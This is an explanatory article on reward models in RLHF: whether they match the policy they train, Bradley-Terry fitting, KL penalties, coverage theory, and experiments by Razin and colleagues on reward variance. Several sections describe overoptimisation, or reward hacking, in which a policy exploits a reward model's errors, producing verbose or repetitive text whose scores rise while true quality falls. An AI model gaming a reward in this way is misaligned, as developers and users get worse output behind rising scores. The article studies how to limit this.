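# On-policy and off-policy reward models in RLHF: when a reward model should match the policy it trains

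## What is a reward model, and what can make it on-policy or off-policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses people prefer. A training run produces far too many responses for people to rate them all, so developers build a second model, the reward model, to rate them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and training adjusts the language model to raise that number. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule for choosing an action in a given situation. In RLHF, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

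Developers build a reward model by training a language model on responses to a set of prompts. The policy it later scores may have a lot in common with that language model, those prompts and those responses, or almost nothing. Researchers call a reward model "on-policy" when it matches the policy and "off-policy" when it doesn't, but they disagree, mostly without noticing, about which of the three has to match.

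### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides the pipeline into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which takes a language model pretrained to continue text and teaches it to answer prompts by training it on good example responses. The result is called the SFT model. The pipeline doesn't stop there because ideal responses are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct response to imitate. It is often much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one.

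The second stage uses those choices to train a reward model. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Anyone could train a reward model on that pair, even if their own policy writes like neither model.

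Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing the output layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that outputs a single number. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's online RLHF course describes the common design, in which the number at the final token is the score for the entire response.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. In each iteration, it generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable.

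*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a simple version of this pipeline, in which annotators compare pairs of responses from the SFT model itself. The reward model's training data then matches the policy's responses at least at the start of RL. Other teams may download their preference pairs, or skip the second stage and use an existing reward model, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats as part of standard practice.

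### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The formula gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

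Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1. The probability is then $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. In effect, the reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 judges would agree with the label.

Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset $D$ of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

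For the pair above, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training update would change the scores much more. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, the loss would be about 0.05, and further training on that pair would change the scores very little.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. The loss is averaged only over $D$. The network returns a score for any text, including responses unlike anything in $D$, but no term in the loss measures whether those scores are accurate. A reward model can therefore fit its own pairs very well and still be unreliable on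 other responses.

### How the policy learns from the scores

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected score, minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $S$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. For example, if a response scores 2, the policy makes it ten times as probable as the reference does, and $\beta$ is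 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × ln(10), or about 0.23, which reduces the score to about 1.77.

Razin and colleagues say one reason for the penalty is to preserve the policy's earlier abilities. A more relevant reason here, given by Ackermann and colleagues, is that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses the reward model learned from. This limits overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

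The experiments on reward models repeatedly use three algorithms to maximise this objective. Each raises the probability of responses that score above some baseline and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually gets its baseline from an extra network that predicts the expected reward, and it clips each update so that the policy can't jump far in one step.
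- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each response with the average of its whole group, usually after dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

A reward model can also be used without training the language model. In best-of-N, the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N = 4 and scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first response. The language model's weights never change, so the reward model always scores the same kind of response, whereas in reinforcement learning each update changes the responses it must score next.

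The Bradley-Terry loss averages over $D$, the collected pairs, while the objective averages over $S$ and the policy's current outputs. The mathematics does not require these two distributions to match.

### What "on-policy" means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers used the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" long before they were applied to language models. The usual definition, given in Ericsson's *Online and offline reinforcement learning* (2023), distinguishes the behaviour policy, which acts and so produces the data, from the target policy, which training improves. An on-policy method uses the same policy for both, while an off-policy method improves one policy with data from another. For language models, Lambert's RLHF textbook (Manning) defines on-policy data as data generated by the current version of the model.

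By this test PPO and GRPO are on-policy, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, because they generate responses, update the policy, discard the responses and generate again. The guide puts generation at about 60% of the computing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy, since it trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In practice the distinction is a matter of degree. PPO commonly makes about four passes over each batch, and by the second pass the policy already differs from the version that wrote the responses. Large systems often generate on one set of machines and update on another, and the two can hold different weights, as the Manning edition notes. ISIR's lecture slides, *From Policy Gradient to Actor-Critic methods*, allow for data that is "more or less off-policy".

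"Online" and "offline" are sometimes confused with "on-policy" and "off-policy". *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) distinguishes online from offline RLHF by how developers acquire the data for the reward model, with offline RLHF starting from an existing preference dataset. An offline pipeline in this sense can still run PPO, an on-policy algorithm, in its last stage.

### Four ways for a reward model to match a policy

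A reward model doesn't generate responses, so the textbook definitions of "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't strictly apply to it. Researchers have borrowed the terms to describe whether a reward model fits a particular policy, so the same reward model can be on-policy for one language model and off-policy for another. The literature contains at least four versions of this idea.

Response match means that the reward model was trained on responses like those the policy produces. Razin and colleagues use "on-policy" in this sense. Their on-policy pairs consist of responses from the initial policy, and their off-policy pairs come from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Response match varies in degree, and they built training sets in which 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of the prompts had on-policy pairs.

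Prompt match means that the reward model was trained on prompts similar to those used in reinforcement learning. It can fail even when response match holds, because a team can sample responses from its own policy but use prompts unlike those in reinforcement learning.

A reward model is a lineage match for a policy if developers initialise it from the policy's own starting model, or from a close relative in the same post-training series, regardless of what data they then train it on. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 models are such a series. The institute trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and released a model at each stage. If a policy starts from the supervised fine-tuned Tülu model, a reward model initialised from any of these three models is a lineage match, but one initialised from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's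 own post-trained version of the same base, is not.

A frozen reward model that fitted the policy at the first update may no longer fit it at the thousandth. A refresh updates the reward model, during or between rounds of training, so that it fits again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "on-policy RM training" in this sense in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, where the reward model keeps learning from the policy's current responses while reinforcement learning runs. Ackermann and colleagues put "off-policy" in their title because the policy has drifted away from the SFT responses in the reward model's training set.

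As a hypothetical example, a software company wants an assistant for billing questions. It fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model on old support conversations to get an SFT model. For preference data, it takes 20,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, has the SFT model write two responses to each, and pays annotators to choose the better one. It initialises the reward model from the SFT model, trains it, freezes it, and runs PPO on real billing tickets. This reward model has lineage match. It also has response match at the start of the run, at least in style, but this match weakens with every policy update. It lacks prompt match because the chat prompts contain hardly any billing questions. The company never refreshes the reward model.

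Suppose an engineer instead uses the top reward model from a public leaderboard, which another laboratory built on a different family of models. This reward model lacks lineage match and very likely lacks response match too. Training it further on the company's 20,000 pairs before using it would restore response match but not lineage match. People differ on whether to call the further-trained model "on-policy".

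### The same word in different papers

In *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) label a reward model "off policy" when it was built from a different model from the policy, regardless of which models wrote the responses in its training pairs. They treat unfamiliar training prompts as a separate fault. The reward models they call "on policy" learned from preference mixtures whose responses came from many different models, including the Tülu SFT model. Razin and colleagues would count many of those pairs as off-policy.

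*Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes the reverse case. It trains its "on-policy" reward model on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, but initialises it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another company. This reward model would be off-policy under the RewardBench 2 labels.

These terms can change meaning even within one paper. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues use "on-policy" to describe responses, which they call "completions". They also use "lineage" in a broad and a narrow sense. When they compare base models, they put Tülu and Llama Instruct in the Llama 8B Base lineage, but when they discuss reinforcement learning, they treat the two as different lineages. The definition above is the narrower one.

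The distinction between the four matches matters because experimenters vary them separately. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained themselves all start from the SFT model, so lineage stays fixed while the source of the responses changes. That design can't show whether lineage matters, and a team can't use findings about lineage to decide whether to collect pairs from its own policy.

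### Two claims to test

One claim is that a matched reward model trains a better policy than an unmatched one of similar general quality. This combines four claims, one for each kind of match, and some could be true while others are false. A fair test varies one kind of match and holds the others fixed. It also has to evaluate the final policy with something other than the reward model that trained it, because a policy can raise that model's score without getting better.

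The other claim is that the most accurate general reward model is the best one for every policy. Anyone who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard relies on this claim. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order, so it depends on which pairs the benchmark contains. The claim therefore holds only if accuracy on the benchmark's pairs carries over to pairs of the policy's own responses (on-policy accuracy), and if ranking is all that matters. Ranking is all that matters for best-of-N, because only the order of the scores decides which response wins. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores, and two reward models with identical rankings can differ greatly in reward variance, which is how widely their scores spread over the responses that a policy is likely to give.

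The two claims lead to different budgets. If the leaderboard is a safe guide, a team can download its reward model and spend nothing on preference data. If matching matters, the team has to build a reward model for each policy. Computing is probably the smaller part of that cost. Malik and colleagues report that one pass of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours, while each of their PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Fresh preference labels are harder to get, and old ones become less relevant as the policy changes.

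## Why might a reward model fail on a policy it was not trained for?

A reward model can fail on a policy in two ways. It can rank the policy's responses in the wrong order, in which case training raises the scores but makes the responses worse. It can also rank them correctly but score them so similarly that training hardly changes the policy, leaving both scores and quality close to where they started.

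### Wrong ranking

Ackermann and colleagues assume that annotators have compared unlimited pairs of responses from the SFT model, so a shortage of labels can't explain any failure. Training gives the parameters with the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs, $\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The reward model can still be imperfect, because there may be no parameters that reproduce human preferences exactly. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. It has to make errors somewhere, and minimising the average loss tends to push them onto responses that the SFT model seldom or never gives, where they add little or nothing to the loss.

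Reinforcement learning then changes the policy. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{now}}$ be the average loss on pairs of the current policy's responses, and $\theta_{\mathrm{now}}$ the parameters that minimise it. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{now}}(\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{now}}(\theta_{\mathrm{now}})$$

At the first update, the policy is still the SFT model, and the frozen reward model is as good as the best one available for its responses. Afterwards it is generally worse than the best one available for the current responses, and training it on more pairs from the SFT model wouldn't close the gap. The error carries over into the policy gradient, the direction in which each update moves the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and updates.

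Suppose, for example, that responses differ only in their level of detail, $x$, and the true reward is $4x - x^2$, so some detail helps and too much hurts. The reward model is linear and gives a score of $wx$. The SFT model only writes responses with $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, whose true rewards are 0 and 3. With unlimited labels on these responses, the Bradley-Terry fit gives $w = 3$, so on its training data the reward model exactly matches the probability that annotators prefer the more detailed response, $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$.

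| Level of detail, $x$ | True reward, $4x - x^2$ | Score, $3x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 |

As training raises $x$ from 1 to 2, the score and the true reward both rise, but the score rises by 3 and the true reward by only 1. Beyond $x = 2$, the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The reward model therefore ranks $x = 4$ above $x = 3$, although the true reward is 0 at $x = 4$ and 3 at $x = 3$. Its expected loss on that pair is 2.91. A linear reward model fitted to responses at $x = 3$ and $x = 4$ would have a slope of −3 and a loss of 0.19, but it would score the SFT model's responses wrongly, because no single slope is right for both sets of responses.

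The example depends on the reward model being a straight line. A reward model with score $ax + bx^2$ can represent the true reward. Pairs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ aren't enough to find it, because they only establish that $a + b = 3$, which the straight line also satisfies. If annotators also compare responses at $x = 2$, the only solution is $a = 4$, $b = -1$, and the reward model then correctly ranks $x = 3$ above $x = 4$, even though nobody compared such responses. So a reward model that can represent the true reward and has broad enough data need not fail when the policy moves away from that data.

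How much this matters for real reward models depends on how badly misspecified they are. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly. That is plausible for any finite network, but a large network's error might be trivial. Their upper bound on the extra loss from leaving the reward model uncorrected does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, which allows for a lasting gap but doesn't prove there is one.

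A toy problem illustrates the argument. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units, far too few to fit the bumps. Its on-policy accuracy starts high and drops quickly as the policy moves, while the true reward improves for a while and then gets worse. The theory predicts this when the misfit is severe, and using only four units almost guarantees a severe misfit.

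The argument is about losing response match during a run. Ackermann and colleagues keep the prompts the same, but changing the prompts also changes the distribution of pairs, so the inequality applies to a lack of prompt match as well. The argument does not depend on lineage. The choice of base model could matter indirectly, since it affects what a reward model can represent and what errors it makes outside its training data, but nothing in the argument implies that a copy of the policy's own starting model would make smaller errors than another model of similar quality.

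### Overoptimisation

The table above shows a small example of overoptimisation. The score rises steadily to 12, while the true reward peaks at 4 and falls back to 0.

Liu and colleagues call this problem "reward hacking" and explain why a reward model's average error is a poor guide to it. Each score can be treated as the response's true quality plus an error. Optimisation favours high-scoring responses, whether they score highly because they are good or because their errors are large and positive. For example, if three responses have true qualities of 5, 5 and 4, and errors of −1, −1 and +2, their scores are 4, 4 and 6. The errors average zero, so the reward model looks unbiased, but it gives the worst response the highest score.

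Even when the policy doesn't change, a reward model can lead to the selection of responses it scores too highly. In best-of-N sampling, a larger N gives more chances of including a response with a large positive error. Reinforcement learning worsens the problem because it changes what the policy writes. Once a response with an inflated score becomes more common, the policy samples more text like it, including kinds that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the reward model's errors may be even larger. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly verbose and stylistically exaggerated responses as typical results.

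Training a reward model on the policy's current responses should therefore reduce overoptimisation without eliminating it, because the reward model will still have some errors that the policy can exploit. Ackermann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Fluri and colleagues (2025) showing that, under distribution shift, even a reward model with low error on its training pairs can produce a policy far worse than the best one available.

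### How broad the data must be

Statisticians describe the breadth of a dataset in terms of coverage. The usual measure, concentrability, compares how often a target policy gives each response with how often that response appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio:

$$C = \max_{y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the target policy and $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data. For example, if bulleted lists make up 1% of the data and half of the target policy's output, the ratio $\pi^*/\mu$ for bulleted lists as a group is 50. In a dataset of 20,000 responses, only 200 would give the reward model direct information about half of what the policy writes.

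Some theories require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a weaker condition, single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. It reports that this condition is necessary and sufficient for bandit problems with a KL penalty. A bandit problem involves a single decision, so RLHF is one if the whole response counts as a single action.

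The optimal policy in these results is the one that maximises the penalised objective, so how well a dataset covers it depends on the strength of the penalty, as *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out. A strong penalty keeps the optimal policy near the reference model, and the SFT model's own responses then cover it well. If the penalty is weak, the optimal policy can be far from the reference model, and the same responses may cover it badly.

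This complicates the case for on-policy data. Pairs from the SFT model match the policy at the start of training, but the reward model must also cover what the policy writes by the end. A public dataset with responses from several stronger models could cover the final policy better than the SFT model's own responses. That depends on whether the policy comes to write like those models, which is hard to predict.

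Even when poor coverage doesn't make learning impossible, it increases the number of samples needed. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how the guarantees have improved. Xiong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with single-policy coverage, the policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, and later work by Zhao and colleagues improved this to $1/n$. With four times as much data, the first bound on the shortfall halves and the second falls to a quarter. The number of samples required still depends on coverage. Andrew Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that on the hardest problems it grows in proportion to $C$, whatever method the learner uses.

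### What the KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty can keep the policy near the reward model's training data only if those data resemble the reference model's own responses. The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If all scores lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can't make any response more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as the reference model does. Responses sampled from the reference model therefore cover the optimal policy up to that factor. Andrew Liu notes that the equivalent bound for token-by-token text generation comes from earlier work. He proves a weaker form for settings where the next state is partly random, such as when an unpredictable user replies between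 the policy's turns.

The bound is reassuring only when the penalty is strong relative to the range of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, the factor is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, Ackermann and colleagues' default, it is about 485 million.

These factors are worst cases, and a response that already has a probability of 1% under the reference model can become at most 100 times as likely. Suppose the reward model gives that response a score of 1 and everything else 0. With a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$), the optimal policy gives the response 2.7% of the time. With a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$), it does so 99.6% of the time. The strong penalty limits the damage if the high score is a mistake, but it also keeps an excellent response at 2.7% if the score is right, because the penalty depends only on distance from the reference model.

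The theoretical results show a similar dependence on $\beta$. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reviews earlier guarantees for methods that use the fitted reward without correction. These methods achieve the fast $1/n$ rate if the data cover every policy, but if the data only cover the reference policy, the guarantee includes a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Pessimistic methods subtract a margin from each estimated reward, larger where data are scarce, and the factor then grows only polynomially under single-policy coverage.

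Andrew Liu gives a case where trusting the fitted reward can lose a constant fraction of the maximum total reward, while a pessimistic method avoids the loss. In this case, the data come from the reference policy and $C$ is modest, but many of the possible actions appear only rarely and $\beta$ is small. The loss probably happens because, among thousands of actions with only a few ratings each, some get better ratings than they deserve by chance, and a weak penalty lets the policy concentrate on them. This can happen once $\beta$ falls to roughly the maximum total reward divided by $\log n$, which is about a tenth of the maximum with 20,000 samples, up to an unspecified constant. Liu also reports a 2024 argument by Huang and colleagues that KL regularisation does not prevent overoptimisation under single-policy coverage. They propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows much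 faster when the policy makes a response many times more likely.

Setting $\beta$ in an RLHF run from these formulas would be a mistake, because Liu's results assume a finite problem in which the learner observes rewards directly and keeps a separate estimate for each action in each situation. A reward model learns from comparisons and has to generalise across responses, since its data almost never include the same response twice. It can also be misspecified, which separate estimates can't be. Pessimism in these theorems deals with scarce data, but it isn't guaranteed to deal with misspecification, as in the earlier example, where the straight line would be wrong with high confidence at $x = 4$ however much data it had at 0 and 1.

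Direct evidence on language models is limited. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL penalty weight $\beta$ for ordinary PPO. This improved the policy's gold reward (the score from a strong reward model standing in for human judgement), but PPO still did worse than it did with a reward model corrected for the policy's drift. In another test, they kept the original reward model but measured the KL penalty from a more recent version of the policy, which in effect loosened the penalty. The win rate against the dataset's reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. So the usual penalty was too strict in this case, because the original reward model was still useful on responses further from its training data than the penalty allowed. Both tests used a single random seed.

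### A flat signal

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training ends if it can run indefinitely. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$, the response that starts at 1% probability rises to 99.6%. But at the start, 99 of every 100 samples get the same score of 0, so they give the policy almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues analyse how long a policy takes to improve under such conditions.

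The central quantity in their analysis is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of a reward model's scores under a policy equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. Suppose a policy has two possible responses, with scores of 0 and 1. If it gives each half the time, the variance is 0.25. If it gives the low-scoring one 99% of the time, the variance is 0.0099. The reward model scores and ranks the responses identically in both cases, so the drop in variance comes entirely from the change in policy.

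A tabular policy shows why variance affects speed. It has a separate adjustable number for every response and converts these numbers into probabilities. With no KL penalty, the gradient for a response's number is the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. With two responses scored 0 and 1, the gradient for the high-scoring response is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the balanced case and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in the lopsided one. In both cases the gradient equals the variance, and the lopsided policy's initial gradient is about 25 times smaller.

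Razin and colleagues' first theorem extends this idea to ordinary language models, which generate text token by token. It assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{c}{8L^2J^2}\cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance averaged over the training prompts, $L$ is the maximum response length in tokens, $J$ bounds how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Earlier work had already shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new step in the proof is that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't quickly recover.

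Reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.0099 multiplies $V^{-1/3}$ by about 2.9, so the lower bound on training time grows by that factor if everything else stays the same. The actual time can grow much more. In the gradient-flow solution for the two-response tabular policy without a KL penalty, raising the average score by 0.1 takes about 0.8 units of time from the balanced start and about 48 from the lopsided one, a 58-fold difference. The bound can also be too loose to be useful for a particular run. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens, the term $8L^2$ alone divides it by 8 million. $J$ could also grow during training and partly make up for low variance, although Razin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that it doesn't in practice. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect slow training when variance is low, but not an estimate of how long training will take.

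The bound holds for any reward function, including true quality, whichever reward model drives the training. It also holds for the negative of true quality, so quality can't fall quickly either. A flat reward model therefore delays overoptimisation, although it also wastes compute.

The second theorem is about accuracy and applies only to tabular policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it improves much faster. The accurate reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate one scores a single good response far above the rest and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. Training still works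 because it rapidly makes the good response more likely, as long as the KL penalty isn't too strong and the starting policy gives that response a reasonable probability.

Razin and colleagues constructed these reward models for a proof, and no one would expect to train one like them by accident. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to train policies poorly. Razin and colleagues add that accuracy still protects against reward hacking, and that this protection becomes more important the longer training runs. For best-of-N, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

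The third theorem is the most relevant to matching, and it again assumes a tabular policy. For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of recursion and have two excellent answers, one built around code and one around an analogy. Reward model A gives a high score only to the code answer, and reward model B only to the analogy. One policy writes the code answer 10% of the time and the analogy once in 10,000 attempts. Both reward models are right to reward the answer they do, but A trains this policy quickly and B trains it very slowly, because the policy hardly ever writes the analogy. If the two probabilities were swapped, B would train the policy faster. Razin and colleagues prove that such pairs of reward models exist, and that the difference in speed can be arbitrarily large even when both policies start with the same average quality.

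Scaling up all the scores increases their variance (doubling them quadruples it). But Razin and colleagues warn that this also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it didn't change the pattern of results in their preliminary experiments. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, which can enlarge small differences but has no effect when all the scores are equal. If the policy produces the high-scoring response 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight samples won't contain it. All eight scores are then equal, and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update.

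The three theorems take a reward model's scores as given. They don't address which responses it learned from or which model it started from, so they don't establish a need for response match or lineage match. They are plausibly connected to response match, though. A reward model that learned from pairs of the policy's own responses had to separate those responses to fit the labels, so its scores are likely to spread out over them, whereas one that learned from other text didn't have to separate them. Razin and colleagues also tested this connection experimentally.

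## Does training on the policy's own responses give a better reward model?

Razin and colleagues varied response match across five reward models while holding lineage fixed. They also held prompt match fixed by taking the prompts for both reward modelling and reinforcement learning from UltraFeedback.

### The mixing experiment

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from AlpacaFarm, a public instruction dataset. They used 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts to train reward models and another 8,284 for reinforcement learning. They varied the share of prompts with on-policy pairs from 100% to 0%, and for the rest used UltraFeedback's own pairs, which were generated by other models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, both to label the better response in every pair and to compute the gold reward.

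Each reward model was evaluated on 500 prompts before any reinforcement learning. On-policy accuracy and reward variance were measured on ten responses per prompt from the starting policy, and off-policy accuracy was measured on the UltraFeedback responses to the same prompts.

| Prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
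| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so on the policy's own responses the fully on-policy reward model was 16 points better than chance and the fully off-policy one about 9. The on-policy model's accuracy of 0.660 is still low for a reward model tested on the kind of pair it trained on, probably because two samples from one small model tend to be similar.

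Reward variance can be compared across the reward models because Razin and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to have the same spread over all 5,000 responses. Reward variance is then roughly the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. That fraction was 63% for the fully on-policy reward model and 31% for the fully off-policy one. The rest comes from scoring some prompts higher than others, which doesn't help an algorithm such as RLOO that compares responses to the same prompt.

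They also built a sixth reward model, with perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.111, by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserved every ranking but left almost no difference between the scores of responses to those prompts. They then used each of the six reward models to train the policy with RLOO for six epochs, in three separate runs. An epoch in their software covers only half of the prompts.

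Razin and colleagues plot the resulting gains in gold reward as curves. They also report five rank correlations between properties of the reward models and the gains after one epoch. Only one ranking of the six reward models by gain fits all five correlations. The ranking can be worked out the same way for four other versions of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B.

| Version | Gain in gold reward after one epoch, largest first |
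|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, flattened, 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 75%, 25%, 50%, 100%, flattened, 0% |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 75%, 100%, 50%, 25%, flattened, 0% |
| Pythia-1B, a different gold reward | 100%, 75%, flattened, 25%, 50%, 0% |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 75%, 50%, flattened, 100%, 25%, 0% |

The reward model with no on-policy pairs came last every time, which is good evidence that some response match helps. The evidence for complete response match is much weaker, since the reward model with 100% on-policy pairs came first only once, while the one with 75% was always first or second. The rankings don't include the size of the gaps, and models ranked next to each other could easily swap places if the experiment were repeated. The last version of the experiment also reuses the reward models from the second, so it isn't an independent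 test.

After the early epochs, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies optimised against the trained reward models than for those optimised against the gold reward itself, and it sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause this overoptimisation. They also found that accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. The early advantage of a high-variance reward model therefore comes with a drawback if training runs for long enough.

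### Variance or accuracy?

In the main experiment, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.507 with off-policy accuracy, and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.940. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that accuracy is useless or harmful on its own.

Much of that impression comes from the flattened reward model. It has perfect accuracy but came second to last, and with only six reward models, one such case can reverse the sign of a correlation. Without it, the rank correlation between on-policy accuracy and gain rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The rank correlation between variance and gain is then also 0.6, because the five remaining reward models rank in the same order by variance and by on-policy accuracy. The main experiment therefore can't separate the two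 explanations, except through a reward model that Razin and colleagues flattened on purpose.

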